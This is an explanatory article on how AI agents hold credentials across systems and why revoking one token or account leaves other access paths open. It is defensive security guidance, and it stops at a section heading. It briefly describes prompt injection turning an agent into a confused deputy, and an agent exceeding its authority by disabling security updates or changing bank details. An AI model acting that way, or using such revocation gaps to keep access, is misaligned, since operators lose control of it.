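# Non-human identities and service accounts in AI agent systems: why revoking one credential may not stop a compromised agent

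## What an AI agent uses to reach other systems

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program reads that text, carries out any request in it, such as a mailbox search, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. The program has to reach other systems to search a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill, and most of those systems check the caller's identity before they respond.

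Software can reach other systems through a non-human identity, which is an account or other identity that those systems recognise and that belongs to the software rather than to a person. Companies have given such identities to backup programs and nightly batch jobs for decades. An AI agent may hold several at once.

Revoking a credential, which means cancelling a password, key or token that an agent presents, closes one access path. An access path is any means by which an agent can act on a system, with or without a credential, and an agent can have many. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agentic system as a model together with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Some agents also start other agents, called sub-agents,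 to do part of a task. Any of these parts may have its own connection to another system.

### Identities, credentials and permissions

The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identity as an attribute or set of attributes that "uniquely describes a subject within a given context". The guidelines concern people, but the definition also fits software. An agent can have a different identity in each system it uses, such as an account name in its company's directory, a registered application at the mail provider and a customer number at the accounting service.

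An account is a system's record of one such identity, along with its credentials. A credential is what the agent presents to prove an identity or a right. Passwords, certificates and API keys are all credentials. An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to another program's interface (its API). A permission is a rule that allows an identity to take a specific action, such as reading one folder or approving payments up to a limit.

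A token is a credential that a service issues, usually for a limited time and a stated purpose. Many of the tokens that agents carry come from OAuth, a standard for giving an application access to an account without handing over the account's password. For example, to let an agent read a company mailbox, an administrator signs in to the mail provider and approves the agent's application. The provider records this approval as a grant and issues two tokens under it. The agent sends the access token with each request, and it expires fairly soon. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent exchanges it for a new access token whenever the old one expires, without further approval from the administrator. In many companies one central service, the identity provider, authenticates accounts and issues tokens that the other systems accept.

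Anyone who holds such a string can usually use it. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on identity for AI agents, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that static API keys and bearer tokens (tokens that work for anyone who presents them) do not prove identity. They recommend tying each token to a cryptographic key that the rightful holder has, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

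A session is an interaction that begins when a client authenticates and lasts until something ends it. During the session, the client presents a session secret instead of its original credential, so it does not have to prove its identity again each time.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what that party may do. A mail provider may accept an agent's token as genuine and still refuse to delete a message because the grant covers only reading. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), describes the service's decision as whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Some systems skip authentication. For example, a file store that accepts every connection from a certain network address authorizes that address, whatever program is running there. The Australian Cyber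 Security Centre warns that when a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, rather than at each request, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

An agent can also act in a person's name. Under proper delegation, the agent proves that a user has given it limited authority, and the service can tell the two apart. South finds that agents often impersonate the user instead, so the service identifies only the user. Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST also report that people give agents their own passwords or run them on a laptop under their own login. The logs then record the agent's actions as the employee's, and the agent has all of the employee's access.

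### Service accounts and workload identities

A service account is an account that an administrator creates for a program to log in with. It has a name, credentials and permissions, much like an employee's account. But no person is present to type a password or confirm a login on a phone, so the credentials have to be stored where the program can read them, such as in a configuration file or a secrets store. Changing the credentials means updating every copy, and administrators often put that off. Fisher and Galluzzo report that keys and tokens for agents are frequently left unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

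A workload identity lets a workload, meaning a running process, container or service, prove who it is without a stored secret. Under SPIFFE, an open framework for workload identity, the process requests proof of its identity from an issuing service. That service checks properties of the process and then issues a short-lived certificate or signed token. Cloud providers similarly let customers attach a role to a machine, so that programs on the machine can obtain temporary credentials for whatever the role permits without a stored password.

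*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for agents, distinguishes workload identity from three other things that people may mean by an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. The distinction matters because a single agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A workload identity proves that a known process is calling but gives no assurance about what that process will do next.

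### Why an agent's permissions are hard to fit

That limit hardly matters for a fixed script, such as one that opens one mailbox every night, copies the attachments to one folder and adds a row to one table. An administrator can read the code, list the calls and grant only the permissions those calls need, a practice known as least privilege. If someone later revokes one of the script's credentials, the script fails when it reaches the line that needs it.

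An agent with the same job receives a goal, such as processing this month's supplier invoices, and chooses its actions at run time. An invoice without an order number might lead it to search old mail, query the purchasing database or message the supplier, so nobody can write down the sequence of calls beforehand. The user's instructions can also be unclear. In South's example, a user uploads a scanned invoice with a voice command, and the agent has to work out how much authority the user meant to give. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but offered no answer of their own.

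An operator who wants the agent to finish its work will therefore tend to grant whatever access it might need. Much of that access goes unused on any given day, but all of it is available if the agent goes wrong. A denied request may not stop an agent the way it stops a script. According to Fisher and Galluzzo, agents can unpredictably try several paths to a goal, and even an agent with narrow permissions may exploit a vulnerability or find an orphaned credential, one that still works but that nobody manages any more.

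Specialists disagree about how much new machinery agents need. Otsuka and colleagues argue that extending the identity infrastructure that exists for people cannot produce what agents need. In their assessment, OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no way to follow authority through a chain of agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) take the other side in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. They define no new protocols and describe how to apply OAuth and workload identity to agents. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how that draft came about, calls the problem "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a successor. The two sides partly agree, since Otsuka and colleagues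 also rate workload authentication as ready for production. Their doubts concern long chains of delegation and the agent's future behaviour, the second of which a better credential does not settle.

### Four kinds of compromise

An agent is compromised when its operator no longer controls or trusts its actions. This can happen in four ways, each giving an unauthorized party control of different things.

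Agents authenticate to services and to one another with keys or tokens. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The thief can then do whatever the credential allows from any computer that can reach the service. The agent may keep working normally, and shutting it down does not disable the stolen copy.

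An attacker can misuse an agent's access without having any key or password. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text in the same context, so it can treat a sentence in an email or on a web page as an instruction. Planting such text is called prompt injection. The joint guidance gives the example of a phishing email that induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. By influencing the agent's choices, the attacker can use every path the agent has to other systems.

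In another scenario from the guidance, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out the actions.

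An intruder who controls the host, meaning the machine or container on which the agent runs, can read the secrets in the agent's files and memory. The intruder can also use access that belongs to the host rather than the agent, such as its cloud role and its position on the network. Replacing the agent's keys does little while the intruder still controls the host and can read the new ones.

Finally, an agent can exceed its authority with no attacker involved. The guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. Such an agent can still use every path it has to other systems, and its login records look ordinary because it presents genuine credentials from its usual host.

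These cases can overlap. Planted instructions may cause an agent to send a key to an outsider, so the incident also involves a stolen credential. In the first minutes of an incident, a security team may be unable to tell which kind it faces.

### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices, which arrive by email. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order, enters it in an online accounting service and files a copy. One sub-agent extracts figures from scanned pages, and another checks suppliers' details. Different people connected the agent to different systems as the need arose, and it now has seven access paths.

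| Path | What it reaches | What gives access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purchasing system and other internal applications | A service account in the company directory, with access tokens that last 60 minutes |
| 2 | The mailbox where invoices arrive | A grant from the mail provider, with a refresh token |
| 3 | The accounting service | An API key that never expires |
| 4 | The supplier database | A tool server that holds its own database password |
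| 5 | Storage and other services in the company's cloud account | A cloud role attached to the agent's host |
| 6 | A file store with past invoices | A network rule that lets the host connect with no login |
| 7 | The systems that the two sub-agents use | The sub-agents' own access tokens, which last 60 minutes |

The tool server in path 4 is a program that offers an agent functions such as searching mail or querying a database. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools and data. South explains that the agent authenticates to the tool server, which then makes its own authenticated request to the system behind it. The invoice agent therefore never receives the database password.

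An accountant notices that the agent has changed a supplier's bank details without being asked. The security team does not know whether someone has stolen a key, planted an instruction in an invoice or taken over the host, or whether the agent went beyond its task. At 10:00 they disable the service account in path 1. They then need to know which of the seven paths still work at 10:01, how long each will keep working, and what it would take to close them.

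## Access that identity inventories miss

The security team needs a list of the access paths that still work at 10:01. Most companies keep several registers of access, and the team would naturally start with four: the identity provider, the cloud permission system, the secrets vault and the access-review tool. Each lists only the access that passes through it, so none lists everything a particular agent can reach.

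### What the four registers record

The identity provider lists the accounts it authenticates and the applications that administrators have registered with it, and it logs each sign-in and each token it issues. An administrator can check there when the invoice agent's service account last logged in. But many applications check passwords against their own user tables, so logins to them never reach the identity provider and don't appear in its log.

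Each cloud provider's permission system covers only that provider's resources. It lists the roles, keys and service accounts in a customer's cloud account and the actions each one allows. If a role belongs to a machine, the entry names the machine but doesn't show how many programs on it use the role.

A secrets vault stores credentials in encrypted form and releases them to approved programs. It can list every credential stored in it and every program that has fetched one. But a program can then write the credential to a file or log, and the vault has no record of that copy.

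The access-review tool imports lists of accounts and permissions from other systems and periodically asks managers to confirm that each is still needed. It covers only the systems someone has connected to it, as they stood at the last import.

Even a complete inventory entry shows little about how an identity behaves. ClearVector, a company that monitors cloud activity, points out in Help Net Security's *Non-human identities are 91% of everything active in production* that an identity provider confirms who authenticated and a cloud configuration tool confirms the settings, but neither can establish whether an identity is behaving legitimately.

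### What falls outside them

Employees mostly log in through one or two identity providers. Adam Ochayon of Oasis Security, which sells tools for managing non-human identities, told SC Media that software identities are more scattered because every online service issues its own API keys, tokens and service accounts and reports none of them to a central register. The invoice agent's accounting key is typical. Someone created it on the accounting service's settings page without using the company's own directory.

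Orchid Security's *The Identity Gap* (2026) reports that 67% of non-human accounts existed only inside a single application, and that 57% of applications had no direct connection to a secure identity provider. Orchid sells software that inspects how applications authenticate their users, and it pooled anonymised data from large organisations in North America and Europe between April 2025 and March 2026. The data came from the applications themselves, so the figures do not depend on survey respondents' guesses. However, the report does not give the number of applications or companies, and organisations that buy a product for finding hidden accounts may have more of them than most.

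Orchid Security's press release *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged* (2026) claims that "invisible" identity outweighs visible identity by 57% to 43%, but the report gives 57% only as a share of applications. The share of identities can't be inferred from that figure, because one application may have three accounts and another thirty thousand.

Identity inventories can also miss keys in configuration files. Orchid found credentials in plain text in the configuration files of 36% of the applications. Entro Security, which sells tools for finding exposed keys, examined hundreds of thousands of exposures in the first half of 2025. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure* (Cabra, 2025) reports that 43% of the exposed secrets were outside code, in places such as build logs, project-management tools and chat messages.

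An employee can often connect an agent to a mailbox or calendar by clicking "approve", without involving an administrator. Each service lists only its own grants, so a company that uses twenty services may have twenty separate lists to check.

A developer can add a tool server to an agent with a line or two of configuration. Any inventory that includes the database behind that server will list it under the tool server's account, with no mention of the agent.

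Network rules usually belong to a different team. A firewall rule contains addresses and ports but no account name, so an identity register has nothing to import.

Sometimes the agent itself is missing from the inventory. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, found that 82% of organisations had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% had high confidence in their view of their agents. Organisations found these agents most often in internal automation and scripting environments. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In a survey by another vendor, Delinea (2026), 82% of organisations were very confident that they could find non-human identities with access to production systems, but fewer than a third checked their inventories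 against real-time use.

### The invoice agent in the registers

The company's setup determines how many of the seven paths the team can look up. Suppose the company buys its mail and its identity provider from different vendors, and its access-review tool imports from the directory and the cloud account. Whoever connected the accounting service pasted its API key into the agent's configuration file, and the tool server keeps the database password in its own file.

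| Path | Identity provider | Cloud permission system | Secrets vault | Access-review tool | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Service account | Listed | No | Its password | Listed | The agent's configuration |
| 2. Mailbox grant | No | No | No | No | The mail provider's list of approved applications |
| 3. Accounting API key | No | No | No | No | The agent's configuration; the accounting service's settings page |
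| 4. Supplier database | No | No | No | No | The agent's list of tool servers; the database's user table |
| 5. Cloud role | No | Listed under the host | No | Listed under the host | The host's settings |
| 6. File store | No | No | No | No | Firewall rules; connection logs |
| 7. Sub-agents' tokens | Only in the log of tokens issued | No | No | No | The agent's own logs |

Of the seven paths, two have an entry in a register, one appears only in a log, and four appear in neither. Storing the API key in the vault would help, and using a single vendor for mail and identity might make the grant visible. The file store would still be missing because that path has no identity to record.

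Vendors disagree about where to start looking. Roy Katmor, Orchid's chief executive, argues in a column for SC Media that teams should begin with the applications and examine how each one authenticates, which credentials it stores and what it calls. Ochayon would begin with the identity providers, clouds and major online services and work outward. Each man's advice suits his company's product, but for the invoice agent each approach finds something the other misses. The agent's configuration leads to paths 1 to 4 but not to the cloud role or the file store. That access belongs to the host, so the team would have to find it in the cloud account and the firewall.

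### Keys that stay in use

An unlisted key would matter less if it soon stopped working. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asked about this in its 2026 survey. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports that SANS surveyed more than 500 security professionals. About 85% of them were in the United States, and companies with 100 to 1,000 employees were the largest group. Greene's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026) states that sponsors supported the research but had no part in the design, data collection or analysis, which sets the survey apart from most sources of figures on this subject.

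SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations saw growth in non-human identities and that 73% were deploying "agentic AI or automations that require credentials". That wording also covers ordinary scripts, so the 73% figure does not measure how many organisations run AI agents.

Greene reports that 59% of organisations in the SANS survey rotate fewer than half of their non-human credentials each quarter. This figure is safer than the survey's best-known result, SANS's claim that 92% fail to rotate the majority of these credentials every 90 days. The 92% counts every organisation outside the 8% that rotate more than three quarters of them, so it includes the 15% that do not know their rate and, by subtraction, roughly 18% that appear to rotate between half and three quarters.

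Infosecurity Magazine reports that organizations avoid rotating credentials for fear that a change will break service accounts. The fear is reasonable where the inventory is poor. Every copy of a rotated key has to change, so an administrator without a full list of the programs that use it will discover the missing ones when they fail. Leaving the key alone avoids an outage, so it may stay valid for years. Cabra reports that more than 2% of the active secrets in Entro's data were over ten years old.

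### Why the published ratios disagree

Companies that sell security products often express the size of the problem as a ratio of non-human to human identities. Veza (2025) reports 17 to 1, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports 109 to 1, and Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) reports 144 to 1. ClearVector found that 91% of active identities were non-human, or about 10 to 1.

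| Vendor | Ratio | What it counted | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearVector | About 10:1 | Active service accounts, execution roles, managed identities and vendor credentials | The Amazon and Google cloud environments it monitors, number not stated |
| Veza | 17:1 | Workloads, service accounts, API keys, bots, tokens, automation tools and certificates | Millions of identities at large companies |
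| Palo Alto Networks | 109:1 | Machine identities, including AI agents | A survey of 2,930 security leaders |
| Entro Security | 144:1 | Non-human identities, 27 million in all | Its customers, first half of 2025 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in how a non-human identity is defined. The invoice agent has one identity if only service accounts in the company directory are counted, but at least seven if every account, key, role and long-lived or delegated token counts: the service account, the mailbox refresh token, the API key, the database account, the cloud role and a token for each of the two sub-agents. The file store adds nothing to either count.

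Definitions alone can't explain the differences, because Veza has one of the broadest lists and one of the lowest ratios. The ratio also depends on which people are counted. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 50 of them are engineers who work in its cloud account alongside 500 roles and service accounts. The ratio is 10 to 1 if only the engineers are counted, but 1 to 2 if all employees are. ClearVector counts only the humans and non-human identities that were active in the clouds it watched.

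The figures also come from different populations. Entro's data comes from customers who had already decided to spend money on non-human identities, as Cabra acknowledges. Palo Alto Networks relied on answers from security leaders, who can only estimate if their inventories miss much of the access. Vendors' figures differ even when their definitions nearly match. Orchid found that 40% of accounts were orphaned, meaning their users were no longer in personnel records, while Veza found 8% using a similar test.

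The ratios are also a poor guide to growth. The gap between Veza's 17 and Palo Alto Networks' 109 comes from different methods, not a trend. Entro measured the same ratio twice, a year apart, and it rose 56%, from 92 to 144. Yet Cabra reports that non-human identities grew by 44% over the year. If both figures describe the same companies, their human identities must have fallen by about 8%. It seems at least as likely that Entro's customer base changed.

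The measurements show only that non-human identities outnumber human ones in all of these datasets, and that most of the organisations SANS asked say the number is growing. A company cannot use a published ratio to work out how many non-human identities it has.

### Shared service accounts

Even an account that every register lists correctly can mislead a security team if several programs use it. Suppose a developer created the service account in path 1 for a script that exports purchase orders every night. A colleague later gave the same name and password to the invoice agent, and then to a second agent that answers suppliers' questions. The directory still has one account, which three programs now use.

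The purchasing system logs the account's name, the time, the network address and the action. If all three programs run on one host, they also share an address. When an order changes at 03:12, the change could have come from the script, either agent, or a thief using the password from that host, so the team cannot tell from this log which program to investigate.

Timing is little help for most requests. ClearVector found that only 20% of non-human activity in production took place during business hours, so a request in the middle of the night is normal. A weekend surge is easier to spot, since weekends accounted for less than 5% of activity. Otherwise the team has to match the purchasing system's log against whatever records each program keeps. Investigators often have to combine evidence in this way. According to Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, Unit 42,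 the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, examined more than 750 incidents in 2025 and needed two or more sources of evidence in 87% of them.

Many organisations let their agents share accounts or identities. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 43% said their agents relied on shared service accounts, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 68% could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. The last question did not cover the harder task of telling one agent from another, or from a script. An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 285 professionals (2026) came closer to measuring this, and found that 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments. Vendors of identity products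 paid for both surveys and helped write the questions. Aembit funded the survey of 228 professionals, and Strata funded the earlier one.

Disabling the shared account at 10:00 stops new logins by all three programs. The supplier-facing agent may fail during the working day, and the order export fails that night. Staff may hesitate to disable the account if they expect these failures, or switch it back on when complaints arrive if they don't. Many teams would face this choice, since disabling identities or revoking tokens was the most common way to contain an agent in the Aembit survey, at 49%.

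Changing the password also stops all three programs from logging in until someone gives them the new one. If they read the password from the same file, the compromised agent gets the new one too.

The lasting fix is to give each program its own account. An administrator can move the programs over one at a time, watch the old account's log until nothing uses it, and then disable it. This has to happen before an incident, because it can take weeks if a script that runs once a month uses the old account. Separate accounts let the team see which program logged in and disable its account without stopping the other two, though they don't show why an agent acted as it did.

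## Why a revoked token can keep working

Disabling a service account stops the identity provider from issuing new access tokens to it, but tokens it has already issued may keep working until they expire, depending on how each service checks them. If a security team disables an invoice agent's service account at 10:00, the agent may still be able to change purchase orders at 10:01.

### How a service checks a token

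Suppose the agent last logged in at 09:40. Its program sent the service account's name and password to the identity provider, which checked them and returned an access token valid for 60 minutes. Since then the program has attached this token to every request to the purchasing system and has not sent the password again.

Many identity providers issue self-contained tokens, often in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT). Such a token contains the account's name, its permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature that the identity provider made with a private key. For each request, the purchasing system verifies the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the token has not expired and reads the permissions. It does this without contacting the identity provider, so it does not detect that someone has disabled the account. At 10:01 the signature is still valid and the token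 has 39 minutes left, so the purchasing system accepts the request.

Other identity providers issue reference tokens, which are random strings with no content of their own, so the purchasing system has to query the identity provider to find out what the token allows. At 10:01 the identity provider finds that the token belongs to a disabled account and replies that it is no longer valid. The purchasing system then refuses the request.

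Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, issues self-contained access tokens. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an analysis by the security consultancy ERNW, reports that an attacker who already holds one can keep using it for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. Microsoft acknowledges the same delay in cloud services that rely on token expiry.

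The 90 minutes is an upper limit. ERNW cites earlier tests by Fabian Bader on Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft 365 data. Graph sometimes refused ordinary tokens early, after an administrator had disabled or deleted the account. Bader made only one series of measurements, so a security team shouldn't count on early refusal.

### What a revocation cancels

The agent's mailbox grant (path 2) involves a refresh token and an access token, and cancelling one does not always cancel the other. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how an application asks an issuer to cancel a token. An issuer that follows this standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, but the ability to cancel access tokens is only recommended.

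| What someone cancels | New access tokens | Access tokens already issued |
|---|---|---|
| One access token | The agent can obtain more with its refresh token, unless the issuer cancels that too | The cancelled token fails wherever the service asks the issuer about it |
| The refresh token | The agent can't obtain any under it | They should stop working if the issuer can cancel access tokens; otherwise they last until expiry |
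| The account | The agent can't obtain any by logging in | They last until expiry wherever services check them locally |

Token issuers differ in how much they cancel when a token is revoked. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a broad policy in which revoking one token also cancels all the application's other tokens for the same user and deletes the stored authorization. Under a narrower policy, revoking only an access token achieves little because the agent can immediately use its refresh token to get a new access token.

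The standard revocation request is also awkward to use in an incident. The issuer accepts it only from the application that received the token, and the request must contain the token itself, so a security team would more often use the issuer's administration console. The issuer returns the same success code for a token it doesn't recognise, so that code does not prove that the request disabled a working token. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the request for events such as a user logging out or uninstalling an application, and they state that it is not generally meant as a defence against token theft.

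*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardised how a service can check with the issuer whether a token is active. The service authenticates itself and submits the token. The reply contains an "active" field, which is either true or false, and may include the token's permissions and expiry time. Each issuer decides what counts as active, but an issuer that can revoke tokens must check for revocation before it replies.

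These two standards only work together. An issuer can record a revocation immediately, but the record has no effect on a service that never checks it. According to ERNW, Entra ID supports neither standard.

### Stored answers and slow servers

Even a service that checks tokens with the issuer may accept a revoked one, because it can store the issuer's reply and reuse it to save time. If the purchasing system checked the token at 09:59 and stores replies for ten minutes, it will accept the token until 10:09, even if the token is revoked in the meantime. Richer warns of this risk but leaves the storage time to the system's designers. The service must not use a stored reply after the expiry time given in it, and highly sensitive systems can turn storage off.

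Large issuers also run many servers, and a revocation takes time to reach them all. Lodderstedt and colleagues require an issuer to invalidate a token immediately, but acknowledge that the change may reach some servers before others. MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens*, a guide for companies that connect to the fitness service, warns that revoked tokens may work "for a brief period" while the service's caches and data stores update, but doesn't specify how long.

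### Cloud role sessions

A program that uses a cloud role receives temporary credentials with a fixed expiry. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a role session lasts one hour by default, and customers can extend it up to 12 hours. Suppose a script uses a long-term key to open a 12-hour session at 09:55. Deleting the key at 10:00 stops the script from opening another session, but the existing session keeps working until 21:55.

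AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke these credentials before they expire. But AWS evaluates the credentials' permissions when a program uses them, so an administrator can remove all their permissions while they are still valid.

AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* documents the usual method, which is to attach a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role. The policy denies every action to credentials issued before a chosen time, so a cut-off of 10:05 blocks the session from 09:55. It also blocks all other programs using the role until they open new sessions.

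The cut-off does not affect sessions opened after it, so the order of the steps matters. If the team cuts off sessions at 10:05 and deletes the long-term key at 10:10, someone with the key can open a new session in between. The team must also delete the key because requests signed directly with it have no issue time, and AWS notes that the policy does not affect them. A host with an attached role, as in path 5, can also keep supplying new credentials to its programs.

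An administrator who wants to spare the other programs can write a rule that denies only particular sessions and leaves the role's permissions alone, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains. Administrators can't directly edit roles managed through IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-on service. For those roles, the procedure in AWS's *Revoke user access* works only if the organisation set up a rule that denies everything before the incident.

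Deleting the permission under which temporary credentials were issued may not immediately stop them from working. According to an answer on AWS's community forum to the question *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, S3 checks each request's signature but not whether the grant still exists.

### When the last path closes

For each access path i, the time from the first alarm to closure is

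T_i = F_i + A_i + P_i + R_i

F_i is the time it takes to find the path. A_i is the time it takes to act on it, including getting approval and logging in to the right console. P_i is the propagation time, until every server has the change and any cached replies have expired. R_i is the remaining lifetime of the credentials already issued, or zero if the service rechecks them on each use.

The agent is contained when the last path closes, so containment takes as long as the largest T_i. If nobody finds a path, its F_i is infinite and the agent is never contained, unless the credential expires and the agent cannot renew it.

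Suppose the accountant reports the changed bank details at 09:45. The team finds the service account in the directory within five minutes and takes ten more to decide to disable it. The team finds the unregistered accounting API key (path 3) three hours after the alarm and needs another half hour to reach the only person who can log in to the accounting service as an administrator. Assume that each change takes one minute to propagate and that the accounting service looks up the key on every request. The figures are illustrative, and a real service might take longer to stop accepting a deleted key.

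| Minutes | Service account (path 1) | API key (path 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find | 5 | 180 |
| Time to act | 10 | 30 |
| Propagation | 1 | 1 |
| Remaining lifetime | 60 at most | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 211 |
| Path closes at | 11:01 | 13:16 |

The remaining lifetime for the service account is a worst case. It assumes the agent requested a new one-hour token just before the change took effect at 10:01, so that the token would last until 11:01. If the identity provider's log shows that the last token was issued at 09:40, the agent's access through the service account ends at 10:40.

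The API key stops working one minute after someone deletes it, but the team has to find it first, which delays containment of these two paths until 13:16. Cutting the service account's token lifetime from 60 minutes to 5 would close path 1 at 10:06 but would not bring containment forward. A complete inventory would help much more. If the team could find the key in five minutes, path 3 would close at 10:21. Path 1 would then be the last to close, at 11:01, and shorter tokens would save 40 minutes.

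A shared key can take longer to revoke, since a team may need approval from every department that uses it. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys.

### Shorter lifetimes and checks on each use

Issuing tokens with shorter lifetimes reduces R_i without changing how services check them, but the issuer has to handle more requests. A thousand agents make 24,000 token requests a day with one-hour tokens and 288,000 with five-minute tokens. Shorter lifetimes also make agents depend more on the issuer being available. During a ten-minute outage, all agents with five-minute tokens would lose access, compared with about a sixth of agents with staggered one-hour tokens.

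Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes in Entra ID but abandoned them as a general solution. In a passage that ERNW quotes, the company says they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

An agent can also do a lot in five minutes. South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. He suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, as well as how long the credential lasts. A token good for 20 changes to purchase orders allows at most 20, however late the revocation arrives. But if the purchasing system runs on several servers, they have to share a count of uses, which brings back some of the central checking that self-contained tokens avoid.

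If a service checks each token with its issuer on every use, a revoked token stops working immediately. But every request then has to wait while the service contacts the issuer. ERNW reports that Microsoft rejected this approach for Entra ID because the extra exchanges would use too many resources and would not scale. If the issuer is down, the service has to refuse every caller or accept tokens it can't verify. Storing the issuer's replies reduces the traffic, but it lets a revoked token work until the stored reply expires.

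Engineers also drafted a proposal for a published list of revoked tokens that services could download periodically. ERNW notes that the draft expired without becoming a standard.

### Pushed revocation notices

An issuer can instead notify services when it revokes access. Services can then still check self-contained tokens locally, but refuse any that a notice covers. Lodderstedt and colleagues mentioned this kind of link between issuer and service in 2013, when there was no standard for it.

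The Shared Signals Framework, from the digital identity standards body the OpenID Foundation, defines how one system sends security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, which apply to "human or robotic users". They include a session revoked by the sender, a changed credential, and a changed detail in a token, such as a role. CAEP and two other final specifications were approved on 2 September 2025, according to the foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page.

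Suppose the identity provider sends a notice at 10:00 that it has revoked the invoice agent's session. The purchasing system matches the notice to the agent's token and refuses the next request, even though the token doesn't expire until 10:40. This works only if the two systems have already set up the connection. If the notice doesn't arrive, the token keeps working until 10:40.

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation (CAE), has been generally available since January 2022. Microsoft says that services such as Exchange Online subscribe to events in Entra ID, including when an account is disabled or a password is changed. When it announced the first rollout, Microsoft said delays of up to 15 minutes were possible.

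In 2026, ERNW measured the delays for four services, testing each combination of service and event three times. SharePoint Online and Teams mostly refused the token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator explicitly revoked access. Microsoft Graph varied from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. When a client moved outside a permitted network, all four services refused the token immediately. Three runs are too few for reliable averages, but they show that delays of minutes are common in some services.

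A bigger limitation is that Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) covers few services. ERNW obtained tokens for 780 Microsoft services and could read 740 of them. Only 33, or about 4.5%, carried the marker for CAE. It was missing from the tokens for Azure Resource Manager, Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. Even when a service supports CAE, the client program must also declare that it can handle it. ERNW found that Microsoft's own programs regularly used ordinary tokens with services that support CAE. Administrators can filter the sign-in log to see which kind of token a program received.

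Because Microsoft relies on notices, it allows CAE tokens to last up to 28 hours. ERNW found this longer lifetime at 7 of the 33 services. It is risky when an event does not trigger a notice. For example, removing a role from an account is not on Microsoft's list of triggering events, and ERNW did not test whether services pick up the change before the token expires. Administrators can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes with Microsoft's sign-in frequency control.

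Continuous access evaluation (CAE) covers AI agents less fully than employees. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for software identities applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph from applications that have opted in. It excludes managed identities, which Microsoft's cloud provides so that programs need no stored password. An administrator can trigger CAE by disabling or deleting an application's identity, or by marking the application as compromised, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes.

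An undated test suggests that continuous access evaluation has not always worked. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* reports that after an application's identity was deleted, its token still worked with Microsoft Graph for up to 24 hours from when it was issued. Microsoft may have fixed this since, so a company that relies on the feature should test it with its own agents.

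### Which services support notices in 2026

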